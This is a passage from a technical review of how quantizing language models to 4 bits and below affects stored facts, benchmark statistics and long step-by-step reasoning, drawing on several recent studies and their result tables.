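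KL divergence avoids the cancellation, but it is hard to convert into a number of changed answers. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals, token by token. The flip rate, the share of tokens whose top choice changed, grew roughly with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only roughly halves the flips. The conversion factor also varied fourfold across models and texts. Total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, was a better guide. The flip rate was close to it almost everywhere, with a median ratio of 1.05.

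### What 4-bit activations remove

A benchmark can miss damage if few of its questions test the abilities that suffer. If 20 of its 1,000 questions concern obscure facts and a model can no longer answer half of them, the score falls by one percentage point. The most detailed study of this problem, *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026), tested four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on question answering. It quantized activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than weight-only int4, and added 4-bit weights as a further check.

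They rotated the input to every linear layer and then rounded it, with one scale per token. They also clipped the largest activations to make the rounding steps smaller, and for each model chose the amount of clipping that gave the lowest perplexity. The tests included 1,000 closed-book questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two reading tests with the answer in a supplied passage, and six sets of questions about long documents. The table gives the TriviaQA results for the tuned settings.

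| Model | Perplexity: full precision | 4-bit activations | 4-bit weights too | TriviaQA: full precision | Points lost, 4-bit activations | Points lost, 4-bit weights too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 8.36 | 8.74 | 56.2% | 5.9 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 | 9.27 | 9.53 | 53.4% | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 | 8.67 | 8.90 | 47.3% | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 | 10.86 | 11.25 | 35.5% | 5.9 | 9.4 |

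With 4-bit activations alone, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, and accuracy on the two closed-book tests fell by 10 to 23 percent of its original value. The Qwen3-4B row shows results with every input rotated across its full width. When one input was rotated only in separate blocks, perplexity rose by 30 percent and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 12.4 points.

Perplexity ranked the settings well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of settings within each model, including some deliberately poor ones. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. The mismatch in size is harder to interpret, because percentages of perplexity and accuracy are different units and there is no reason to expect them to be equal. Comparing errors that produce nearly the same perplexity is more informative. On Llama-3.2-3B without clipping, the real rounding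 error gave a perplexity of 8.84, and artificial noise of the same power gave 8.94. The model lost 227 of its 777 correct closed-book answers with the rounding error and 506 with the noise.

The average of six standard commonsense and language tests was even less sensitive. Two versions of Qwen3-1.7B with perplexities of 14.2 and 15.0 differed by only 1.5 points on that average, but by 7.8 points on a task that involved pulling facts out of documents.

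The lost facts were mostly rare ones. As a rough measure of rarity, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three full-precision models could answer each question. Under its best 4-bit setting, each model lost 43 to 51 percent of the correct answers to questions that none of the others could answer. On questions that all three others could answer, most models lost 6 to 9 percent of their correct answers, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19 percent. The gap remained among answers given with similar confidence at full precision, where models lost 38 to 56 percent of the rarest answers and 9 to 12 percent of the most common. This suggests that the gap isn't just due to rare answers being lucky or shaky to begin with.

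Each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained 44 to 58, so the gains did not cancel the losses. One likely reason is the format, since a changed answer is less likely to be correct by luck when the question has no short list of options. Closed-book tests may therefore show damage that a multiple-choice average hides.

The study did not test models with only their weights quantized on closed-book questions, so its factual results do not establish what weight-only int4 quantization removes. It did test them on retrieving a value paired with a key in a string of random tokens. 4-bit AWQ raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 19.9 to 21.0 and cut its retrieval accuracy from 48 to 38 percent. But 4-bit GPTQ raised the retrieval accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 44 to 49 percent, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu have no explanation for the improvement.

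### Why deleting small values is worse than adding noise

The artificial noise in that study was a control. If only the size of an error matters, then random error of the same size should do the same damage. This follows from the curvature formula once the gradient and the interactions between values are dropped:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j F_j\,\varepsilon_j^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is the error in activation $j$ and $F_j$ measures how sensitive the loss is to it. Squaring removes the sign. Sathyanarayanan and Xu therefore replaced the real error with two kinds of matched noise. Gaussian noise had the same average power as the real error. Sign-randomized error kept the exact size of every individual error and flipped its sign at random.

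Without rotation, the prediction fails badly. In one experiment, activations at a single point in the network were rounded to 3 bits, and the models were tested on induction, which means repeating whatever token followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The actual rounding error left the models with 0.1 percent of their original accuracy, while Gaussian noise left 68 percent and rounding error with randomized signs left 70 percent.

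The difference comes from the deadzone, the range around zero in which every value rounds to zero. Suppose one activation is 70 and a hundred others are 2. At 4 bits the step is 10, so all hundred become 0. If the next layer adds them up, it gets 0 instead of 200. Now suppose each of the hundred values has a random error of +2 or −2 instead. Most of these errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about $\sqrt{100} \times 2 = 20$. The individual errors are equally large in both cases, but the rounding errors are all −2, so they add up and remove the entire signal.

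In the unrotated models, 93 to 98 percent of the values entering one type of layer rounded to zero at 4 bits. A full rotation reduced this to about 20 percent, and those values held only 0.5 percent of the input's total squared size. The rounding error then behaved much more like noise. Llama-3.2-3B lost 227 closed-book answers to the real error and 242 when the error's signs were randomized. It lost 506 to Gaussian noise, which can match the error's total power but spread it differently across individual values, so the choice of control matters.

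Weights have a deadzone too. By the earlier bell-curve estimate for groups of 128, int4 rounds about 16 percent of weights to zero, but these hold only 0.2 percent of the total squared size. The error from weight-only int4 should therefore act mostly like noise. At 2 bits, the 84 percent of weights that become zero hold about 42 percent of the squared size, so deletion probably causes much of the damage. In studies of refusal, researchers have also used matched perturbations to test whether rounding harms safety training more than random error does.

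### How large a difference has to be

If a model correctly answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A score of 70 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} = 0.046$, or 4.6 points. On 30 questions, the same score has a standard error of 8.4 points, and each question is worth 3.3 points. Questions that share a passage are not independent, so the formula understates their standard error. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the formula gives.

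Giving both copies of a model the same questions removes much of this error, because many questions are easy for both or hard for both. Only the questions on which they disagree help show which is better. If the copies are equally good, the paired difference in accuracy has a standard error of about $\sqrt{f/n}$, where $f$ is the share of answers that flip and $n$ is the number of questions. Kübler and colleagues give 10 percent as a typical flip rate, with accuracy near 50 percent. At those rates, the standard error on 1,000 questions is 1.0 point if the scores are paired and 2.2 points if they are treated as independent. For a one-point loss to equal two standard errors, a test would need 4,000 paired questions or 20,000 unpaired ones.

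Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's 1947 significance test. If the int4 copy is no worse, each changed answer is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 110 tosses about 20 percent of the time, so the 60 losses and 50 gains in the earlier example would not be statistically significant. With 80 losses and 30 gains, the probability would be below one in 100,000. With enough questions, they could detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 points.

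They conclude that accuracy works well when the statistics are right, whereas Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not enough. The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. For Clef, 436 losses against about 430 gains are no evidence that the 4-bit model is worse, but they clearly show that it behaves differently from the original.

For models that sample their answers at random, repeated runs reduce the error further. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question four times halves the variance of the score. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour being tested. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a single model that scores 50 percent on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Comparing two models question by question and averaging over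 repeated answers reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores to 1 or 2 points.

Small gains at int4 are usually noise. Rounding adds no information about the right answer, and if it has no real effect on ten benchmarks, about half will still show a gain by chance. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports quantized versions of Vicuna-7B that beat the original on two benchmarks while their individual answers diverged from the original's. In *Compress and Forget* (2026), a test of recall among distractors, Phi-3.5-mini's score rose from 57.2 percent at full precision to 59.5 percent at int4, while the scores of two other models fell. That study ran thousands of trials, so sampling error alone may not explain the rise. But the 8-bit copy, which should be closer to the original, scored only 53.0 percent, so the rise at int4 is poor evidence that coarser weights improve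 recall.

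## Which facts does a quantized model lose first?

Quantization first removes the facts that a model barely learned, and most of those are rare. The number of facts lost at 4 bits is much less certain. In a small model trained on invented biographies, int4 rounding removed more than 90 percent of the measured knowledge, but a good 4-bit copy of a model a thousand times larger answers trivia questions almost as well as the unquantized version.

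### Counting facts in bits

Nobody knows how many facts a model has learned from the web, so the share that rounding removes is hard to measure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating short biographies of imaginary people. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random from lists of known length. A model cannot work out a random fact from other facts, so it has to store each one to answer reliably.

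Information theory measures the size of a fact in bits. Picking one university from a list of 300 takes $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits, and all six attributes together take 47.6 bits. A trained model that gives the right university a probability of 1/300 has learned none of the 8.2 bits. If the probability is 1/2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has learned 7.2 bits.

Knowledge capacity $R$ adds up the learned bits for all $N$ people and divides by the number of parameters $P$:

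$$R = \frac{N\left[(\log_2 N_0 - p_1\log_2 e) + (\log_2 S_0 - p_2\log_2 e)\right]}{P}.$$

$N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses on a person's name and on the six attributes, and the factor $\log_2 e$ converts them to bits. Each bracket is the uncertainty before training minus the uncertainty after it. The formula includes names because the model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names occur in its data.

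Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with between one million and half a billion parameters. The models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it stated each fact 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits with GPTQ lost essentially nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the maximum to 0.7 bits per parameter. The loss was larger when the facts were long strings or came from long lists of possible values.

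A four-bit weight has room for two bits of knowledge, so the format is large enough to hold the facts. But the loss matters when memory is limited, because an 8-bit model with half as many parameters takes up about the same space as the int4 model and, on these figures, would hold about 40 percent more facts.

### Rounding a model that is already full

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, used the same kind of biographies to compare several quantizers on identical checkpoints. They gave their "25M" model, which has 27.3 million parameters, facts about 1.12 million people to learn. That is 2.25 bits per parameter, more than the model can store. At full precision it learned about 1.72 bits per parameter, or 47 million bits in total.

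| Method | int8, bits per parameter | int8, megabits | int4, bits per parameter | int4, megabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | 1.710 | 46.8 | 0.136 | 3.7 |
| GPTQ | 1.674 | 45.8 | 0.142 | 3.9 |
| AWQ | 1.672 | 45.7 | 0.122 | 3.3 |
| NF4 | – | – | 0.174 | 4.8 |
| QAT | 1.593 | 43.6 | 0.999 | 27.3 |

Round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization to int4 cut the model's knowledge from about 42 bits per person to 3.3. Every post-training method tested at 3 bits scored zero. The quantization-aware training (QAT) models come from separate training runs, but they show that 4-bit weights can hold about seven times as many facts as post-training rounding leaves in them.

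The paper's main subject is ternary models, whose weights can take only three values. Under the usual training schedule, these models learned facts and then seemed to lose most of them. Capacity in the 25M models rose to about 0.34 bits per parameter, then fell to between 0.12 and 0.25. The problem started with the birth month, which the models never learned to predict. Once the learning rate fell into a certain range, the output weights for the twelve months grew without limit, and the models began making confident but wrong predictions. A schedule that moved the learning rate quickly through that range prevented the loss of capacity.

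It is unclear how much knowledge these models lost, as Paudel and Sheshappanavar say themselves. Their formula adds up the losses on all six attributes, so a confident error on one can cancel out real knowledge of the other five. They count a negative total as zero. In one collapsed model, the loss on the birth month was 6.7 bits per person higher than in a model that had not collapsed, while the losses on names, birth cities and birth years hardly differed. The birth month difference is worth 0.27 bits per parameter, more than the entire gap between the two models' scores (0.338 and 0.120).

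The same arithmetic could exaggerate the damage from rounding a finished model to int4. One full-precision 25M model also predicted the month no better than chance, and its token scores within the date reached 1,878. An error of one percent in a score that large would be enough to make the model certain of the wrong month. After RTN, 3.3 bits per person remain, fewer than the 7.1 bits that a perfectly learned name earns, so the model may be getting no credit for any attribute because it is wildly wrong about one of them. Scoring each attribute separately at int4 would show whether this happened.

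### A larger model and real trivia

In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał found far less damage in the open-weight model Qwen3.6 27B. He tested 55 quantized copies on the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, 1,400 trivia questions. Copies at 5 bits or more matched the original, and good 4-bit copies nearly did. Accuracy dropped at 3 bits and fell faster at 2 bits, starting with the most obscure questions.

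Li designed the questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The idea is that better training can teach a small model to reason, but not to deduce the year a museum opened. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size.

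Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. He put each question in the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly. The last tier holds questions that none of the six got right. He dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15 percent of the total.

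| Tier | Example | Qwen3.6 27B at full precision | Correct answers out of 200 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The strait between Sicily and mainland Italy | 99.5% | 199 |
| 2 | Saturn's second-largest moon | 97.5% | 195 |
| 3 | The composer of *Prince Igor* | 78.5% | 157 |
| 4 | The highest mountain in Oceania | 38% | 76 |
| 5 | The founding year of the Norwegian Olympic Museum | 10% | 20 |
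| 6 | The research field of a particular computer scientist | 3% | 6 |
| 7 | The opening year of a bridge in El Brull, Spain | 4% | 8 |

The top three tiers provide little evidence about what Qwen lost, because the original model got only about 34 of those 600 questions right. Li also reports that about nine questions in tier 7 are too easy for that tier and that some correct answers there are lucky guesses. The evidence that obscure facts are lost first therefore comes mainly from tiers 3 and 4.

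The tiers also measure how difficult questions are for other models, not how rare the facts are. Qwen3 32B, an older model of similar size, got every tier 4 question wrong. The tier 4 facts that Qwen3.6 27B does recall are probably close to the limit of what it learned, so their margins are likely to be small. But small margins may not be the whole explanation, since Sathyanarayanan and Xu found in tests of 4-bit activations that rare facts were more fragile even at similar confidence. Precision also seems to affect how well models learn rare facts, since *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models learn them more slowly in 4-bit pretraining.

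Whether a model keeps a fact seems to depend on how often the training text states that particular fact, and even a famous thing can have facts that are rarely stated. In Li's data on the most prominent entities, models got names right 73 percent of the time but founding or opening years only 47 percent. For obscure entities, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Thousands of pages name a famous bridge but few say when it opened, so a quantized model is likely to lose the date before the name.

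### Why accuracy tracks divergence

Across the quantized copies of Qwen, accuracy fell almost linearly as KL divergence from the original rose, with a correlation of −0.981. The copies ranged from nearly lossless to badly damaged 2-bit ones, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. The result does not show that we can use KL divergence to tell which of two good 4-bit copies is better.

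Felicio found that the number of changed tokens grows with the square root of KL. This is compatible with a net loss that grows linearly with KL if small disturbances change answers in both directions. Gains and losses then each grow in proportion to the disturbance and mostly cancel, leaving a net loss that grows with the square of the disturbance, as KL does.

Migdał also compared quantized copies with smaller models. On Li's trend, cutting the number of parameters to a third would lower accuracy by about 8 points, while cutting the bits per weight by about the same factor lowers it by almost nothing. Below 4 bits, accuracy falls faster than it does with a smaller model. Migdał attributes this to quantization being "blind" to the data, whereas training a smaller model optimizes every weight for it.

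### Why do the two results differ?

One possible reason is that the small model was full. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models near their capacity store facts with so little redundancy that removing one of $L$ layers could destroy much more than $1/L$ of the knowledge. With no spare copies, an error in almost any weight would harm some fact. This would also help explain why their models kept more at int4 (0.7 bits per parameter) than the one in *Linger and Lose* (0.14 with GPTQ). The first figure is the best result from models with many different loads, while the second comes from a single overloaded model.

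Qwen probably stores fewer facts per parameter, because it also has to store grammar, code and reasoning skills, and because web text is a poor way to teach facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 exposures when seven-eighths of the training text was junk. But the web also contains far more facts than a 27-billion-parameter model can hold, so Qwen may not have room to spare. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared light and full loads of facts, but only in ternary models trained from scratch. Under the usual training schedule, the 25M model kept 49 percent of full-precision capacity at the light load and 9 percent at the full load. With a better schedule, the load made no difference. Rounding the weights of trained models at several loads would be a more direct test.

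Model size is a stronger explanation, because small models also lose a lot at 4 bits when they have learned from natural text:

- *Saying, Not Knowing* found significant losses in the ability to define rare words in five Q4 copies, all of models with at most 4 billion parameters.
- *Bits and Memories* (2026) measured how well models can repeat passages of their training text. In a model with 410 million parameters, NF4 removed nearly three-quarters of this ability, while 8 bits removed almost none of it. Out of 32 tokens, the model reproduced about 28 before its first mistake at full precision and about 12 at NF4.

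Word-for-word repetition is a strict test, since a single changed token ends the match. Still, these results make it unlikely that artificial biographies alone caused the heavy losses. Size cannot be the only protection either, because larger models usually also differ from small ones in their training.

The artificial data may still make the contrast look sharper. Every fact in the biographies appears equally often, so none has the large margin of a fact repeated a million times on the web. About 394 of Qwen's 661 correct answers are in the two easiest tiers, where rounding does little harm. If a 4-bit copy lost a tenth of the correct answers in the other five tiers, its overall score would fall by only 1.9 points. A copy that nearly matches the original overall could therefore have lost a noticeable amount of less common knowledge.

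The choice of quantizer does not explain much. In the small model, the four post-training methods all ended up between 0.12 and 0.17 bits per parameter, and changing the calibration text hardly mattered. The formats differ more. Paudel and Sheshappanavar used one scale per 64 weights, which comes to about 4.25 bits per weight with 16-bit scales, while a Q4_K_M file of a similar Qwen model holds about 4.9. If the extra bits all went to finer levels, they could more than halve the error power. The small model lost almost nothing at 8 bits and almost everything at 4, so a fraction of a bit must matter a great deal somewhere in between, but Paudel and Sheshappanavar did not test 5 or 6 bits.

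Finally, the two studies use different measures. If the probability of the right answer falls from 90 to 60 percent, the score on a trivia test doesn't change, but measured knowledge capacity falls by 0.6 bits. Lower confidence alone could not easily produce the collapse in the small model. Averaged over a name and eight other values (counting the day, month and year separately), the loss is about 4.3 bits each, or a twentyfold drop in the typical probability of the right value. But a few extreme errors could produce the same total, so a count of correct answers on the same biographies would help show how widespread the loss is.

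### Erased, or stored but out of reach?

A wrong answer does not prove that a fact is gone. Suppose a model is asked for a founding year and about 500 years are plausible, so identifying the right one takes about 9 bits of information. At full precision, the model gives the right year a probability of 40 percent and its nearest rival 38 percent. Rounding the weights changes these to 37 and 40 percent. The model now answers wrongly, but it still has about 7.5 of the 9 bits, 0.1 fewer than before.

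A model can also fail to use a fact it has stored even when its weights haven't been rounded. Allen-Zhu and Li describe models trained on only one fixed biography of each person. These models could recite the biographies, but even after fine-tuning on questions about some of the people, they could answer almost none about the rest. Models trained on many wordings of each biography could use most of what they had stored.

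Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested this distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), using 13 ordinary language models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the original text leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. The model attempted each test eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

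The most capable models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without first writing out intermediate reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They were only a few percentage points less likely to encode rare facts than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. Li's results were compatible with this, as reasoning helped most with moderately hard trivia and not at all with the hardest tier.

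The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact but all four to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of the four, it would count as knowing only 66 percent of the facts. The original text may also contain clues that let a model guess. But neither effect easily explains the difference between rare and popular facts, since the tests are the same for both.

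Calderon and colleagues' method would suit a comparison of int4 copies with their originals, though they did not make one. If a 4-bit copy fails a question but still completes the original sentence, rounding has made the fact harder to reach without erasing it. If it fails both, the information may be gone or too faint to use. Some studies find traces of the right answer in 4-bit models' activations even when the output is wrong. Unreliable recall is easier to repair, for example with a better prompt, whereas an erased fact has to come from a document or more training.

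### Why multiple-choice scores can stay level

Multiple-choice tests understate the loss of facts partly because models can guess correctly. If a model completely forgets 10 of 100 facts, its closed-book score falls by 10 points. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it would still guess about a quarter of those answers correctly, so its score would fall by only about 7.5 points.

The options also exclude most of the wrong answers. Suppose the right university outscores each of 299 others by three times the typical rounding noise, and the noise affects each of the others' scores independently. Each wrong answer then has about a 0.13 percent chance of overtaking the right one. The chance that at least one does is 0.4 percent when the options include only three wrong answers, and 33 percent in a closed-book question, where all 299 are possible. In practice, some wrong answers score closer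 to the right one than others, but the closest is often missing from the options. The model can then still pick the right answer even if it has slipped to second or third place in closed-book recall.

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognize a fact rather than recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that models did much worse when a question reversed the direction of a fact, but the disadvantage disappeared when they offered four options. The wrong options were of the same type and theme as the right answer, so the models could not just rule out absurd ones. Offering options protects less against rounding errors when they include the wrong answer the model rates most likely, because the gap that rounding has to close is then as small as in a closed-book question.

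## Why does long step-by-step reasoning suffer?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and on a hard problem it can run to 20,000 tokens. Rounding the weights can change the outcome at any of those tokens. With a good quantizer, these models still lose little accuracy at 4 bits. At 3 bits and below, many make more mistakes and write longer chains, and some find the right answer but keep writing.

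### Four bits are nearly lossless, three are not

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, its large reasoning model. The tests were GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems), AIME-120 (120 problems from a much harder American contest), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The paper calls a loss of up to 1 point lossless, 1 to 3 points fair, and 3 or more risky. The table gives the change in the average score of the four Qwen models, using whichever of AWQ and GPTQ did better.

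| Model size | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −1.4 points | −10.7 points |
| 7 billion | 63.3% | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| 32 billion | 74.5% | −0.8 | −3.2 |

By these thresholds, two of the four 4-bit models are only fair, though differences of about a point could be noise in tests this small. At 3 bits, three of the four are risky and the fourth falls just short of that threshold. Choosing the better quantizer after seeing the scores also makes the results in both columns look better. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 16.6 points with 3-bit AWQ, compared with 10.7 with the better quantizer.

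Quantization reduces accuracy more on harder problems. With 3-bit AWQ, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.4 points on GSM8K, 4.8 on MATH-500 and 15 on AIME-120. Length could be the cause, since hard problems need longer chains, but they also contain more steps that are difficult for the model, and these scores can't separate the effects of length and difficulty.

### Longer chains for the same answers

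A test score doesn't measure how much a model wrote to reach its answers. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured both scores and output length, using several weight-only quantizers and always taking the model's top-ranked token. They ran six reasoning tests, including AIME25 (the 30 problems of the 2025 contest), and three general tests. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

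| Weights | AIME25 | Six reasoning tests | Three general tests | Change in chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 76.7% | 72.5% | 63.7% | – |
| int4, RTN | 50.0% | 61.2% | 65.3% | +42.5% |
| int4, GPTQ | 73.3% | 71.6% | 60.7% | +12.0% |
| int4, AWQ | 80.0% | 73.2% | 63.3% | +8.2% |
| int3, GPTQ | 63.3% | 67.1% | 61.0% | +48.7% |
| int3, AWQ | 20.0% | 45.7% | 60.3% | +276.1% |

AWQ's apparent improvement on AIME25 at 4 bits comes from a single problem. The 4-bit RTN copy solved eight fewer problems, and its score on MBPP, a set of 100 simple Python tasks, also fell from 92 to 65 percent.

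Scores on the three general tests barely changed, even when AWQ at 3 bits ruined the model's performance in mathematics. All three tests are multiple-choice, a format that hides damage. But GPQA-Diamond is also multiple-choice, and int4 RTN cut the score on it from 70 to 58 percent. One difference is that the model writes about 7,800 tokens of reasoning for each GPQA question.

The last column is what Lian and colleagues call the CoT Token Inflation Ratio (CTIR). For one test it is

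$$\mathrm{CTIR} = \frac{\bar\ell_q - \bar\ell_o}{\bar\ell_o} \times 100\%,$$

where $\bar\ell_q$ is the average number of tokens in the quantized model's chains and $\bar\ell_o$ is the original's average. On BBH, a mixed set of reasoning puzzles, int4 RTN lengthened the chains from 2,674 to 5,470 tokens, which is an inflation of 104.6 percent. The table averages this ratio over the six reasoning tests.

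The 276.1 percent figure for int3 AWQ comes mostly from the two programming tests. On one of them, MBPP, the model's reasoning chains grew from 4,692 to 49,609 tokens. Planning a short Python function shouldn't take that many, so many of those runs probably continued until they were cut off. On the other four tests, the chains grew by an average of 85 percent. The overall figure therefore combines somewhat longer reasoning with runs that probably would not have stopped on their own.

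Quantizing a larger model, Qwen3-30B, with int4 RTN made its reasoning chains 43.0 percent longer without lowering its accuracy, which was 75.6 percent on the reasoning tests, against 74.8 at full precision. With AWQ, the chains were 14.4 percent longer at 4 bits and 32.8 percent longer at 3 bits. The extra text was at least partly repetition. On MBPP, 3-bit GPTQ copies of both Qwen models wrote more steps for most problems, and more of those steps closely resembled another step in the same chain.

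Longer outputs can also cancel the gain in speed from four-bit weights. The int4 software that Lian and colleagues used generates tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version, but an int4 copy of Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish the BBH benchmark, compared with 285 seconds for the original.

Liu and colleagues had found that 4-bit copies write chains of about the same length as the originals. Their result mostly agrees with the later study, because they measured AWQ, which lengthens chains only a little at 4 bits in that study too. Longer chains at 4 bits come mainly from crude rounding.

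The calibration text also matters a great deal. When Lian and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B on Wikipedia text, it averaged 28 percent, with reasoning chains of 30,000 tokens. When they calibrated it on the model's own mathematical reasoning instead, it averaged 65 percent, with chains of 12,000 tokens. Some of the damage that other studies attribute to 3-bit weights may therefore come from calibrating on text that contains no reasoning.

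### Do small slips add up?

Both studies suggest that rounding errors accumulate over a long chain, but neither tests the idea. In its simplest form, a chain has $n$ steps, each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of success is then

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose the original model makes an error on 0.1 percent of steps and the quantized copy on 0.15 percent. They would complete 20 steps without an error 98 and 97 percent of the time, a difference that hardly any test would detect. Over 1,000 steps, those figures fall to 37 and 22 percent. A small, constant increase in the error rate could therefore damage long reasoning while barely affecting short tasks. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) supports the constant rate, though on a different kind of task. It found that an int4 customer-service agent made 1.3 to 2 times as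 many errors as the original, and that ratio did not grow as conversations got longer.

The length of the reasoning does not by itself explain the size of the loss. With int4 RTN, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points on both MBPP, where the unquantized model writes about 4,700 tokens, and AIME25, where it writes about 21,300. It lost only 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, where the length falls between those two. This is a rough check because the tests also differ in difficulty.

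The formula also assumes that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that a chain can contain errors and still end in the right answer if the model can go back and correct them. If the models in the example repaired nine errors in ten, they would succeed 90 and 86 percent of the time over 1,000 steps, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 4. If rounding also lowered the copy's repair rate to eight in ten, its success rate would fall from 86 to 74 percent. Rounding could therefore do more harm by weakening the model's ability to notice mistakes than by adding mistakes.

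How often real models correct their mistakes is uncertain. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recover from detected failures on step-by-step tasks two to three times as often as ordinary chat models, but on one set of visual puzzles they still recovered only 23 percent of the time. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's final accuracy by 40 percent on average. The drop was 43 percent on hard questions and 33 percent on easy ones, so difficulty explains only part of it. A proper test of the compounding explanation would need to compare quantized models with their originals, which neither study did.

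The simple formula should fit best when a model writes one short solution and rarely revisits earlier steps. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven chat models of this kind, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With 4-bit AWQ, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.5 to 69.8 percent on MATH, a large set of competition problems, and Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 24.0 to 8.0 percent. An 8-bit method left the 0.5B model's score unchanged.

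They then looked for the first faulty step in each wrong solution. Five language models judged every case, and people settled the disagreements. The categories were:

- conceptual errors, such as misunderstanding the problem
- method errors, such as applying a formula where it does not hold
- execution errors, such as a slip in arithmetic or algebra
- reasoning errors, such as a conclusion that does not follow

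Conceptual errors made up 59.6 percent of the full-precision models' failures, and each other error type accounted for about 13 percent. Method and execution errors made up a larger share of the failures that appeared only after quantization. Li and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly harms procedure and calculation, and affects high-level understanding less.

The two sets of failures involve different problems, which weakens that conclusion. The full-precision model failed on problems that were too hard for it, where we would expect misunderstanding. The new failures are all on problems the model had solved before rounding, so it must usually have understood them. If the original model answered again with some randomness and failed on a problem it had previously solved, that mistake would probably be a slip too. A fairer comparison would also classify the failures from such reruns.

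The labels also mark only the first faulty step, so they leave out later mistakes and have no category for a correct solution that the model later abandoned. Compounding errors would explain why more answers are wrong, but not why the model abandons correct solutions or why its chains of reasoning become several times longer.

### Right answers that the model abandons

At 3 bits, many failed chains of reasoning contain the right answer. For *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, researchers at Meta sorted the errors that DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model made on MATH-500. They counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the correct solution but did not give it as its final answer. GPT-5 did most of the sorting, after its labels matched human labels in over 95 percent of cases.

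| | Full precision | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.6% | 71.6% | 47.0% |
| Average tokens in the chain | 5,200 | 6,800 | 23,400 |
| Wrong answers out of 500 | 72 | 142 | 265 |
| Overthinking errors | 19 | 39 | 139 |
| All other errors | 53 | 103 | 126 |

Overthinking, or failing to stop reasoning, accounts for 52 percent of the failures under 3-bit AWQ, against 26 percent at full precision. If every overthinking error had counted as a success, the AWQ model would have scored 74.8 percent and the original 89.4 percent, a gap of 15 points instead of 39. By that measure, overthinking accounts for more than half of the lost score. Other errors also more than doubled, so the AWQ model is worse at solving problems as well.

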